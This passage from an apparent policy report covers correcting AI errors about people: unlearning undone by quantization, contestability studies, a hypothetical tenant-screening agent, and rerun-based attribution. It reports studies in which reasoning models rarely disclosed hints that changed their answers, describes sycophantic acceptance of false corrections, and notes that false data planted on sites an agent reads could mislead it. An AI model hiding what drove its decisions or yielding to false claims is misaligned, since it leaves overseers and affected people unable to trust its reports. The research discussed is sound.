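The effect of unlearning can disappear when a company compresses the model. To run models cheaply, companies often round each weight to one of a small number of values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives figures for an 8-billion-weight model. Unlearning may change a weight by about 0.000001, while the gap between neighbouring values in a common 4-bit format is about 0.00084, or 840 times as large. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before unlearning, and the old text comes back. An earlier study found that up to 83 percent of the supposedly forgotten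 material could return.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that compressing models by rounding their weights to 4 bits restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit before compression. Rounding to 8 bits did not restore the content. Several teams have proposed fixes, such as making each change to the weights large enough to survive rounding. A regulator that orders a company to make a model unlearn something should at least test the compressed version that the public uses.

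Unlearning is also a poor fit for Holmen's complaint. The false story about him probably had no source to unlearn, and most likely arose because the model had almost no information about him. Removing what a model has learned about someone could leave the same kind of gap, which the model might fill with another falsehood. Unlearning has a similar problem in the public figure's case, because removing the wrong birthday doesn't add the right one.

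### Retraining

If a false claim came from the training text, a company can delete it and train a new model from scratch. This is the most thorough remedy, but nobody will do it for one person. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that the energy for training alone can cost up to several million dollars.

In practice, a correction takes effect only in the next model. OpenAI filters a person's verified details out of future training after a successful deletion request. It now also masks many names, phone numbers and other identifying details in the text it trains on. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and says it did not build its current models on them.

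A new model may drop an old falsehood and invent another, so someone has to check each new model. OpenAI admitted to the Canadian regulators that it had never measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about individuals in general. It has since added tests that include questions about people and short biographies of notable figures. These tests would help catch errors like the wrong birthday, but a test built around notable figures would probably have missed the falsehood about Holmen.

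### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Whether anyone has a right to these changes depends partly on whether a model's weights are personal data. In a discussion paper reproduced in *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a study of document retrieval, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argues that a language model stores no personal data, so people's GDPR rights can't apply to the model itself. They can still apply to a system's inputs and outputs. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that Denmark's regulator takes the same view of the weights, reasoning that they record statistical relationships between pieces of words.

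The EDPB, the board of European regulators, disagrees, saying that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and that a company must assess whether someone could extract personal data by means they are reasonably likely to use. This is the better approach, because researchers have recovered identifiable information from some models. If a stranger can extract a person's phone number with the right prompt, it matters little to that person how the model stores it.

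Holmen's case doesn't clearly meet the extraction test, since the murder story was probably never in the training data, but it may not need to. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the murders as fact, using Holmen's full name and true details about his family. Even on Hamburg's view, he could therefore demand that the company running the chatbot correct its output.

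The dispute matters more for what a regulator can order. If only the output is personal data, the company may be able to comply through blocking or search, without changing the weights. If the weights are personal data too, a regulator has a stronger basis for ordering the fine-tuning that noyb requested, and anyone who downloads a model might owe duties to the people it can describe. On the present evidence, Holmen would be better served by an order about the output, checked by repeatedly asking the chatbot about him in different words, with search on and off.

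## What do people need in order to contest a decision?

The laws described earlier give people rights to an explanation, a correction or a review. Someone who never gets the letter about the decision, or can't take a day off work to answer it, gains little from these rights. Two groups of researchers have interviewed affected people about what makes it hard to contest a decision and what would help.

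Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (*Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, 2024) studied people seeking land or housing from the state. Near Chennai in southern India, they met 20 applicants from Irula communities, an Indigenous group, who needed a free land deed before they could build a house. They also spoke to three people working with a local non-governmental organisation (NGO) and six officials. In two cities near Boston, they interviewed six people who used or had applied for housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff. Humans made these decisions without algorithms. The researchers chose these decisions because governments are developing algorithms for similar ones, but the researchers accept that people might behave differently if an algorithm were involved.

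For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in Europe and North America about an imaginary case involving an algorithm. All of them had let their homes to short-term visitors. The case was based on a system Amsterdam had designed to estimate the probability that a home reported to the city was an illegal holiday rental, so that officials could decide which reports to investigate. The system was not yet in use by January 2024. In the interviews, held in the summer of 2023, each host read a letter, adapted to their own city, warning that officials had found their home to be an illegal rental and could fine them up to €21,750. The letter gave them six weeks to object by phone. The hosts then read a sheet about the system and discussed what they would contest. A third of them knew a lot about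 AI and a third knew little, but all had at least a bachelor's degree.

### A letter that arrives and makes sense

People near Boston can wait years for public housing, and the housing authority removes applicants from the waiting list if they don't answer its letters in time, generally within ten days. One woman checked on her application regularly for about a decade, then found on a visit that her name was no longer on the list. Staff told her only, "It's not here. Reapply."

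The authority uses certified mail, which requires a signature, but that doesn't help someone in a homeless shelter who rarely checks the mail, or someone who can't read English. One employee waited a couple of extra days before sending refusals to shelters, and added a Google translation if she happened to know the person spoke no English. Karusala and colleagues suggest combining letters with digital messages and letting applicants name a second contact, such as a case manager.

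Irula families had the opposite problem, because officials sometimes claimed never to have received their applications. The NGO's coordinators told families to keep dated copies and asked officials to sign them at each follow-up meeting. A deployer could solve this cheaply by giving everyone a receipt.

Once a warning arrives, people want to know why they got it. All the hosts put this first, regardless of how much they knew about AI. The information sheet gave a typical technical explanation, a list of inputs that had raised the risk score, such as "Street code +3.87" and "Anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5." One host objected, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

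A host can't do much to contest a decision if the city gives her only a street code. She could respond if the city told her that a neighbor had reported tourists at her address on June 3 and that it had no rental licence on file for her. If she had a licence, she could send a copy, and if the tourists were her cousins, she could say so.

Hosts who knew little about AI mostly didn't care how the system worked, because they didn't see how knowing would help them. Those who had worked on AI fairness wanted to question the choice of inputs and how developers had built the model. Some hosts began to question the system itself only when they imagined having rented to nobody, since that is hard to prove. A few said they wouldn't normally have read the information sheet, although it prompted some hosts' concerns about the system. A short notice with the details available separately would therefore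 suit most people, but somebody other than the recipient needs to read those details.

### Why people don't answer, and who helps them

An immigrant from El Salvador won an appeal after a housing authority near Boston denied her priority status. She told researchers she still didn't understand why it had refused her. Her case manager understood the reason and guided her through the appeal. When asked whether she would appeal again, she said no, because "I don't wanna bother anybody."

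The Irula applicants were more willing to press their claims, especially in groups, but doing so cost them more. They lost pay when they travelled to government offices. Officials often asked for bribes or forgot applications until someone reminded them. Residents of one village said a local leader had held back their housing because they hadn't supported him in an election.

The NGO's coordinators, who were also Irula, went with applicants to meetings and tracked their applications. When officials ignored individual requests, the coordinators organised people to act together. One woman couldn't get a widow's card because her husband had disappeared and she had no death certificate. The district's top official repeatedly refused her and others in her position, then provided the cards immediately after they protested as a group and the media took notice.

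Lawyers near Boston helped because they knew which facts mattered. A tenant facing the loss of her housing benefits might only apologise and promise it wouldn't happen again. A lawyer would explain that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression and describe how her doctor might change her medication, giving the authority a reason to let her stay. Karusala and colleagues suggest including common defences with the explanation of a decision, so that people without a lawyer can recognise their own.

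They call this kind of help "accompaniment," a term from global health for staying with someone until that person considers the task finished. Their evidence shows how helpers make a difference, but not how often. They recruited many applicants through the NGO, lawyers and case managers, so they probably met too few people who had managed alone or given up. The study of 43 AI disputes described earlier, in which individuals rarely acted without allies, also suggests that helpers matter.

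The hosts wanted help too, even though they were well educated and their case was hypothetical. Many asked for an independent third party who understood both law and data science. They would usually handle their own case alone, but thought it would work better to challenge the algorithm as a group. One said they wouldn't immediately try to discredit the AI if nobody else they knew had got the letter.

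### Asking before deciding

The hosts agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes wasn't their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One wanted city employees to contest the AI's result before sending the letter. Another suggested that the city discuss its reasons with people before issuing any warning.

The housing authority near Boston already does something similar. If it might refuse an applicant because of a criminal record, it first writes to ask for the applicant's side. Few people reply, and the authority's deputy director wondered whether applicants get the letters.

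Karusala and colleagues propose having an algorithm prompt people for more information when their scores are close to the threshold. This would catch many doubtful cases but miss some of the worst errors. In the earlier loan example, a file overstated a woman's debt by $60,000, so her chance of repaying was estimated at 40 percent instead of the correct 80 percent. A lender that questioned only applicants between 45 and 55 percent would not have asked her about the debt. It would do better to show every applicant the few inputs that matter most and ask whether they are right.

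### What institutions and designers propose

Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to Australia's consultation. Most came from academics and companies, including some that might have to run a review process themselves, so the submissions are better evidence of what institutions would accept than of what affected people need.

The steps they proposed, from notice to a reviewed decision, are much like the ones Diakopoulos describes. But none of the submissions explained in any detail how someone would request a review, the step where many of the applicants in India and near Boston had trouble.

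The submissions disagreed about who should review decisions. The organisation that made a decision is usually best placed to reverse it, though Adobe warned that a duty to do so could burden small businesses. Others wanted an independent body, such as an ombudsman or a court, but courts are slow and expensive. The Law Council of Australia argued that "there can be no proper form of contestability without enforceability." The accounting firm KPMG argued that victims shouldn't bear the whole burden of complaining.

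The 2022 proposal *Contestable AI by Design*, by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, goes beyond appeals. Drawing on earlier research, it lists five features that a contestable system should have:

- safeguards against harmful behavior
- ways for people to control or override automated decisions
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let affected people and outsiders scrutinise the system

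It also lists six development practices, including quality checks and a design process that brings disagreements into the open.

Yurrita and colleagues point out that this framework and the Australian one are both based on theory. Their own interviews support the calls for explanations and human review, and add much more about collective action, which earlier frameworks barely discuss. But they also note that Alfrink's team found in later work that public agencies often lack the staff and money for all this.

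### The parts of a usable process

These studies, together with the laws and cases described earlier, suggest that a usable process has nine parts.

| Part | What the deployer does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Uses more than one channel and a language the person reads | Evidence: people near Boston lost their places after missed letters |
| Decisive inputs in plain words | Names the facts that decided the case and where they came from | Evidence that people want specific reasons; argument that decisive inputs would provide them |
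| A simple way to answer | Accepts replies by phone, online, by mail or in person, and gives a receipt | Evidence: lost pay, language barriers and missing applications |
| Help from others | Lets someone act for the person and tells her where to find advice | Evidence from both interview studies |
| A reviewer with authority | Gives the reviewer the evidence and the power to change the decision | Evidence that people prefer a human; argument about authority |
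| A deadline | Answers within a fixed time | Mostly argument |
| Protection during review | Delays the harm until the review is over | Mostly argument |
| Reasons for the result | Explains what the reviewer checked and concluded | Mostly argument |
| Passing the correction on | Sends it to everyone who received the wrong data | Argument |

The interview evidence is about what people went through or said they wanted. Neither team measured how many wrong decisions any process put right.

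The deadline needs to be stricter for the deployer than for the person contesting the decision. Near Boston, the ten-day limit applied to applicants, and the authority was more flexible about it once a lawyer got involved. A limit on the deployer, like the 30 days US credit bureaus have, is much more helpful to the person who is waiting.

People are easiest to protect during a review when a deployer is taking something away from them. An agency can hold off collecting a disputed debt, as Australia's royal commission recommended after Robodebt, and a platform can leave a driver's account open unless there is a safety risk. Protecting an applicant who was refused a home is harder, because keeping an apartment empty during the appeal harms the next person on the waiting list. A fast review may be the best protection available to that applicant.

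Clear reasons can also save reviewers time. The housing authority's executive director said some appeals take place just so staff can explain what an application needs. Those hearings might have been unnecessary if the first letter had explained this.

Telling recipients about a correction matters most when many decisions use the same file. Suppose a credit bureau has sent three lenders a report that lists a stranger's debt as the applicant's. If the bureau corrects only its own file, each lender can still refuse her based on the old report, and she has to find and fix the same error three more times. The GDPR requires organisations to tell recipients about corrections, but the case for doing so rests on this reasoning rather than on a study of how often it helps.

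### Could an AI do the review?

The hosts generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought an AI couldn't change the result or go beyond stock answers, and that a person would better handle cases the rules didn't fit. The worry about stock answers is out of date, since language models can now read and discuss a licence or a bank letter. Whether a reviewer, AI or human, can change the result depends on how much authority the deployer grants.

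Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, offer another reason why people prefer human review. They theorise that people want control over the process because it improves their chances, and that a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly.

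People's preferences alone are not enough to choose a review process, because someone with a false record wants a reviewer who will listen, but so does someone who hopes to talk their way out of a fine they deserve. A popular process may correct no more errors than an unpopular one. To test this, researchers could take files whose true contents they know, assign them at random to different review processes, and count the errors corrected and the true entries wrongly changed.

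Diakopoulos objects to AI reviewers because challenges involve norms as well as facts. This objection applies most clearly when the loan applicant accepts that her file is accurate but disputes the bank's policy. If the bank's own system settled that dispute, the bank would be judging its own case. Diakopoulos also cites Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who hold that a reviewer needs access to the reasons that justify an output and the authority to act on them.

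Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that computation can't replace a judge's judgment when a rule depends on values that people still dispute (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). This happens when a case is new, when settled facts don't determine how the legal standard applies, or when values can't be measured against each other. Many corrections involve none of these problems. For example, whether a debt belongs to the applicant or to a stranger with the same name is a question of fact, and an AI with the right documents could often answer it.

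The argument for AI review is mainly about speed and consistency. National Australia Bank told the Australian consultation that human review can introduce bias and produce results nobody can reproduce. Other submissions mentioned tired or complacent reviewers and the difficulty of handling large numbers of cases. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarises Zoe McCallum's argument that an AI knows the law thoroughly and judges the same way at any time of day. Downes replies that humans sense things about a case that they can't put into words. That may be true, but a reviewer can't explain such impressions to the person who lost.

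The Irula families' experience is a stronger argument for AI review than either of these, because the people they dealt with asked for bribes and forgot applications. A consistent machine would do neither, but it would give people in shelters extra time, as the employee near Boston did, only if someone had made that a rule.

Speed and consistency also help little if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. US credit bureaus already automate most of their dispute handling, and often just confirm that two databases contain the same error. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) proposes a more ambitious system that explains its reasoning in stages, assesses people's objections and, when an objection succeeds, revises how it makes decisions. This is a position paper, so it doesn't show that such a system would correct more errors. Any AI reviewer would need evidence from outside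 the disputed file, or it would repeat the first system's mistake.

Human reviewers may become less useful as AI improves. The law professor Thomas Smith argues that deferring to a machine is often rational when its advice is reliably better, but that years of deferring may erode people's ability to control it. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he especially worries about institutions that require reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. A deployer could reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they uphold or overturn a decision.

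A deployer could divide reviews between AI and people. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) reports a similar approach to courts, in which Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath try to identify which parts of a case a model could handle without offending due process. For corrections, an AI could check a disputed fact, rerun the corrected file and approve the change if the evidence supported it. A person with authority would take any case the AI would refuse, and any dispute about a rule or an opinion. People with good evidence would get quick answers, and no one would be refused by an AI alone. The main risk is that people filing false corrections could try different stories until the AI approved one.

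## Should AI agents show affected people the inputs that decided their case?

A bank that scores loan applications usually chooses its model's inputs in advance. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as browsers, databases and email, and finds many of its inputs while it works. It may read hundreds of items for one case and a different set for the next, and some of those items may concern people who have never dealt with the agent.

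In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a lettings company's AI agent that judges a prospective tenant's reliability from incorrect information. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that if an agent picks its own sources and draws inferences from them, it becomes hard to find the original error or undo its effects.

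### A refused tenant

Suppose a woman named Ana Ruiz applies for an apartment that costs $1,400 a month, and the landlord has an agent screen her. The agent's trace is the record of what it read, did and produced at each step. Here is a shortened version:

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read her application | Earns $5,000 a month; has lived in Denver since 2019 |
| 2 | Read her credit report | No missed payments |
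| 3 | Emailed her employer | Employer confirmed her job |
| 4 | Searched court records for her name | Eviction judgment for $3,100, Tucson, 2023 |
| 5 | Saved a note | "Applicant has a prior eviction" |
| 6 | Read a reference from her current landlord | "Always paid on time" |
| 7 | Compared the results with the rental criteria | Recommended refusal |
| 8 | Emailed her | "You do not meet our rental criteria" |

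The judgment is against a different Ana Ruiz. Anyone comparing steps 1 and 4 might suspect this, but the applicant sees only the email. Asking the court to correct its record wouldn't help her either, because the record is accurate and the agent wrongly treated it as hers.

The note at step 5 makes things worse by leaving out the city, the date and the source. If the agent keeps its notes, she may be turned down at the landlord's other buildings too, and nobody reading the note could tell where the claim came from. People the ICO consulted also said that false information in an agent's memory is likely to affect many decisions.

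### What the public can learn about agents

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers. The other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each document showed what the agent does and how people can stop, check, repair or challenge its actions.

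| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Thirty documents clearly acknowledged effects on people other than the user, but few included a way for those people to find out about an action or challenge it. *Contestable AI by Design* was the only clear case of contestation, and it is the general framework described earlier, which isn't about a working agent.

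Shi and DiFranzo started from known sources, searched academic databases and official documentation, and kept documents detailed enough to analyse. Each document had to show at least one mechanism connecting the model to the outside world, such as a tool or a permission system. This rule probably made tools and traces look more common than they would in a random sample. One person did most of the classifying, and no second person repeated it independently.

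The audit can't show how many deployed agents let people contest their actions. A company may describe its complaints procedure in its terms of service, or have one it doesn't publish, and complaints have little relevance to a research paper about a coding agent. But the gap also appears outside research papers: nine of the 17 non-research documents clearly described traces, while only one clearly described contestation. A landlord choosing an agent from documents like these would learn much more about what it can do than about how a tenant could object.

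### From permission to contestation

Shi and DiFranzo argue that an agent can be fully observable to its operator and still leave the people it affects without a remedy. They propose following a single action through seven stages and looking for the place where the connection breaks. For Ana's refusal, the stages would be:

1. **Permission.** The landlord authorises the agent to screen her and says which sources it may search.
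2. **Action.** The agent sends the refusal.
3. **Trace.** A record connects the refusal to the court judgment and the rental criteria.
4. **Checkpoint.** The agent pauses before sending the refusal, while someone can still stop it.
5. **Validation.** A separate check confirms that the judgment belongs to her, using evidence other than the agent's own note.
6. **Recovery.** The landlord withdraws the refusal and deletes the note, or compensates her if someone else has the apartment.
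7. **Contestation.** She can identify the decision, reach the person responsible and get a remedy.

A company that has most of these can still fail Ana if its complaints form doesn't connect to the trace, because the employee who reads her complaint may see only the words "prior eviction." Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action an identifier, so that Ana could quote a case number and staff could find the evidence. They also want the affected person to see only the action that involves her, the basis claimed for it, the provider responsible and the available remedy.

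A "claimed basis" could still be as vague as "our rental criteria." Ana needs to know about the Tucson judgment, so someone has to pick it out from everything else the agent read.

### Can the agent say what decided the case?

Asking an agent for its reasons is the easiest way to find a decisive input, but the agent may leave that input out. Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are complete by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer) acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20 percent of the time.

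*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to a question under different conditions. The reasoning behind opposite answers scored 96 percent as high on similarity as the reasoning behind matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed by a statistically significant amount when its answer did. Someone reading only the reasoning would often have had trouble telling what changed the answer.

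*Lie to Me* (2026) describes more encouraging earlier work, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That work tested only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. The paper also describes research showing that a model's reasoning can seem faithful while leaving out key factors.

These experiments mostly use artificial quiz questions, and an agent would probably mention an eviction more readily than a planted hint, because an eviction is an ordinary reason to refuse a tenant. But the agent might give "insufficient rental history" as the reason when the eviction judgment decided the case. Ana would then collect references from old landlords and be refused again. The agent's explanation is a good source of guesses about which input decided the case, but the landlord still has to test them.

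*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that when another AI read the trace to find the cause, the best method identified the right step only about 14 percent of the time on a 2025 benchmark of AI agent failures. Newer models may do better, but they would still be inferring the cause from a transcript.

Tools that interpret a model's internal activity haven't solved the problem either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. They then let it use three of these tools, and none improved its predictions over those it made from the transcript alone.

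### Running the case again

Karvonen and colleagues established the right answers by editing the prompt and running the model again. One model, Gemma-3-27B, was given a short piece of code and got the range of a function's output wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30. The names had caused the error, though they didn't affect what the code did.

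The system has an AI investigator run 5 to 15 experiments for each puzzling behavior, at a total cost of about $1 to $2. Most of these cases involve an ordinary conversation, so investigating a long agent task would cost more. Still, the cost is low enough that a landlord could hardly call it a serious burden when deciding about someone's home.

An agent can rerun a case from partway through. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a method that removes one of the ten documents a search returned, keeps the earlier steps unchanged, and reruns the agent from there. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) also keeps the earlier steps fixed, because rerunning a whole task uses a lot of resources and later steps may change for unrelated reasons.

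For Ana, the rerun would start at step 4 with the search result replaced by "no matching records," which is what a correct search would have returned. Starting at step 7 would be a mistake, because the agent would still have its note about a prior eviction. The landlord would also run the original version again from step 4, to see how often the agent refuses her with the judgment included. Suppose the results are as follows:

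| Version | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original search result | 46 |
| Judgment removed at step 7, note kept | 45 |
| Judgment replaced at step 4 | 4 |

The judgment was almost certainly decisive. An agent can reach different decisions from the same inputs, so the earlier test of whether an input was decisive needs a small adjustment. The landlord has to compare how often the agent refuses her with each version of the inputs. Reliably detecting a modest difference, such as a 60 percent refusal rate versus a 50 percent one, would take nearly 400 runs of each version. With rates that close, though, it would matter more that the outcome of her application depended largely on chance.

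### Why reruns can mislead

Randomness is hard to remove from a model's answers, even when developers set its temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, to zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting produced 80 different answers. The answers differed because how busy the servers were affected the calculations. Special software reduced the 80 answers to one, but a change of hardware or software version can still alter the result.

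Randomness also makes it harder to tell which step mattered. Shah's method repeats one step without changing its inputs and lets the agent continue from there. Repeating an early step also gives every later step another chance to turn out differently, so the early step can seem important even if it had nothing to do with the refusal. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a repeat still changes the outcome. For Ana that would probably be step 7, where the agent recommended refusal. That step may be the right answer for a developer who wants to know when the refusal became inevitable, but Ana needs to know about the false information from step 4.

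Mahale's alternative changes one step and reuses the original random draws for all later steps. In a simple four-step model, this usually identified the step that retrieved the information, whereas Shah's rule always identified the step that acted on it. The two methods gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs. With Mahale's method, though, the decisive retrieval seemed to have no effect in about one run in ten, because its direct influence and its influence through a later step cancelled out. A company therefore can't rule out an input's influence just because one rerun gave the same result.

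These methods search for an unknown cause. Ana's case is easier because she can say which item is wrong and what should replace it, so running both versions many times from the same point, as in the table, gives a fair comparison.

Testing one input at a time can also miss combined effects, as it did with the two errors in the loan file. If the agent had read both the Tucson judgment and a commercial database's copy of it, removing either one would leave the other. The agent would still refuse Ana, so neither record would look decisive. The opposite problem arises if the agent refuses only applicants with both an eviction and a low income. Removing either fact changes the result, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average each step's effect over many combinations of the other steps. In a test where two steps caused a failure only together,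 the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero to an irrelevant third step.

Dividing responsibility helps a developer decide what to fix, but it matters less to Ana. If either of two corrections would have got her the apartment, she can use either. She is worse off when two records contain the same falsehood. In that case, the landlord should remove every item that contains the disputed claim, including the agent's own notes.

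The landlord can save money by first showing Ana the inputs most likely to have decided her case, then rerunning it after she objects. If the agent read 300 items and each run costs ten cents, testing every item 50 times would cost $1,500, and testing every pair 50 times would cost about $224,000. If Ana says which fact is wrong, the landlord needs only 100 runs, which cost $10.

Some steps can't safely be repeated. A rerun shouldn't email Ana's employer again, so it has to use the reply recorded in the trace. If the agent asks a new question during the rerun, the trace won't contain an answer. Shah tested the method only with simulated tools, and neither Shah nor Mahale has tried it on a working system that makes decisions about people.

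### What the landlord has to keep

All of this requires the landlord to keep a good trace. Mahale proposes that a trace record the order of the steps and which earlier results each one used. To allow a rerun, it must also preserve the randomness in the original run. Ana's landlord would also need a copy of the court search results as the agent saw them, because the website may have changed since then.

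EU law doesn't yet require such a record. As Mahale points out, the AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since August 2, 2026, but a regulation adopted in July postponed the Act's logging duty for most high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. Even then, the Act will set minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and companies will have to keep logs for only six months. Someone who learns after seven months why several landlords refused her may find that the logs have been deleted.

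### What Ana should receive

Once the landlord knows that the judgment was decisive, four sentences are enough:

> We refused your application because our screening agent found a 2023 eviction judgment from Tucson against an Ana Ruiz and treated it as yours. When we reran your application repeatedly without that judgment, the agent nearly always approved it. If the judgment isn't yours, reply to this message by June 10, quoting case 4471, and tell us why, for example by saying where you lived in 2023. A member of staff who can change the decision will answer within three days, and we won't let the apartment to anyone else before then.

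This shows her which fact to dispute, why it matters, what evidence would help and who will act on it. It leaves out the agent's searches, its instructions and the 299 other items it read.

The landlord would do better to ask her about the judgment before refusing her, as the short-term rental hosts in the earlier interviews wanted. That wouldn't require a rerun, because an eviction is an obvious thing to check. A rerun is more useful when the decisive input isn't obvious, or when the landlord claims that a false record made no difference.

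### Who should see the inputs?

One possible rule is that the company must always disclose everything the agent used. Its main advantage is that the company can't hide an embarrassing input by deciding it's unimportant. But Ana's trace includes a letter from her current landlord, who may have written it in confidence, and court records about strangers with her name. It might also include passwords or details of the landlord's computer systems. Ana could also easily miss the one item that mattered in such a long file.

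Shi and DiFranzo don't think companies should even record as much as possible, because detailed traces can become surveillance. They prefer to give developers, auditors, users and affected people different views of the same record. This makes sense for Ana, as long as her view includes the facts that decided her case and the company can't reduce them to a vague phrase.

Disclosure only on request would be cheaper, and much of data protection law already works this way. But people have to know there is something to ask for. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when someone doesn't know that an organisation is using their information. Ana knows she applied for an apartment, but the refusal doesn't mention an agent or a court search. An agent can also affect someone who hasn't applied for anything, such as a traveller whose booking a colleague's agent cancels.

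Automatic notices could be limited to consequential decisions, such as those about housing, work, credit or medical care. Moving a meeting by ten minutes wouldn't require one. Whether a notice is required should depend on the final decision, not on how important each step seemed at the time. For example, saving a note about an eviction can seem trivial, but another agent may later use it to refuse someone a home.

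A company could instead show the trace only to an independent reviewer. This protects secrets best, and the reviewer could look for patterns across many cases that no single applicant would see. But a reviewer doesn't know the applicant's life. In this example, a careful reviewer might notice the mismatch because the two women lived in different cities. If both had lived in Denver, Ana might be the only person who could immediately say the judgment wasn't hers.

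It would probably be best for the company to automatically send a short notice of the decisive inputs after any consequential decision against someone, and to provide the other information about that person on request. If the dispute continued, an independent reviewer would see the agent's full trace. This costs more than disclosure only on request, but most of the cost comes from finding the decisive inputs, and a company that can't find them has little basis for defending its decision.

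Privacy, security and trade secrets would still justify some exceptions. The notice to Ana can give the city and year of the judgment without the other woman's address. A neighbor's complaint is harder to disclose, because describing it may reveal who made it. The landlord could disclose the allegation without naming the neighbor, or leave the complaint out of the decision if even that would put the neighbor at risk.

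Security is a stronger reason for withholding an agent's methods than for withholding the facts it found. Telling Ana about the judgment would do little to help a fraudster, but publishing every warning sign the agent checks for would help fraudsters avoid them. Someone who knows which websites an agent relies on could also plant false information there. If the company suspects fraud, it might reasonably show some inputs only to the reviewer, at least while it investigates.

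Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because the notice contains a fact about Ana, not the model's weights or the agent's instructions. The landlord can also keep reruns from exposing its rental criteria by rerunning the case only with corrections that Ana has some evidence for.

### What regulators and AI companies have said

The ICO's January report says organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal information, and that the UK's rules on automated decisions still apply. Organisations must be transparent even when they have no direct relationship with the person or got the information from someone else. The report doesn't say people must see the inputs that decided their case, and the ICO states that reports in this series are not guidance or formal regulatory expectations.

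In May 2026, the ICO said it would produce dedicated guidance on agents over the following year. It opened a call for evidence on October 8, when ICO official Richard Nevinson said "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

The ICO's call for evidence closed on November 20. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), Rijo counted 30 requests for evidence, eight of them about transparency, more than on any other theme. These cover summaries written after a task and audit trails showing what an agent did and with whose data. Another request is about how logs can support lawful decisions made in several stages. Such summaries could help Ana, but only if they reach her as well as the landlord. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions,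 according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The ICO can take such a code into account when it enforces the law, but the call for evidence is not binding. In mid-November, the contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should take instructions only from Anthropic, the business using the model and the user, but should still consider other people's interests. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says that by default models should treat text in web pages, files and tool results as information rather than instructions to follow.

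These rules would give Ana only part of what she needs. An agent that followed them shouldn't lie to her about the eviction, but it could tell her "You do not meet our rental criteria" without lying. The rules govern the model's conduct, so they don't require the landlord to keep a trace, send her a notice or have someone review her case. If she wrote back that the judgment wasn't hers, the agent should treat her message as a claim to consider, not as an order. That is sensible because anyone can deny an eviction, but her chance of getting the apartment would then depend on how well the agent can tell a true correction from a false one.

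## How can models be trained to accept true corrections and resist false ones?

Ana Ruiz is telling the truth when she tells the landlord's agent that the Tucson eviction isn't hers, but another applicant could falsely say the same about their own eviction. An agent that accepts any objection, a failure researchers call sycophancy, would clear both applicants, while one that ignores good evidence would refuse both, even if Ana enclosed a 2023 lease from Denver. Training against one of these failures can make the other worse, so a developer has to measure both.

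### Two measures

Suppose the landlord tests four agents on 200 old disputes and knows that 100 of the corrections were true and 100 were false.

| Agent | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everyone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually right to change | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Usually wrong to change | 10 | 50 | 60 |

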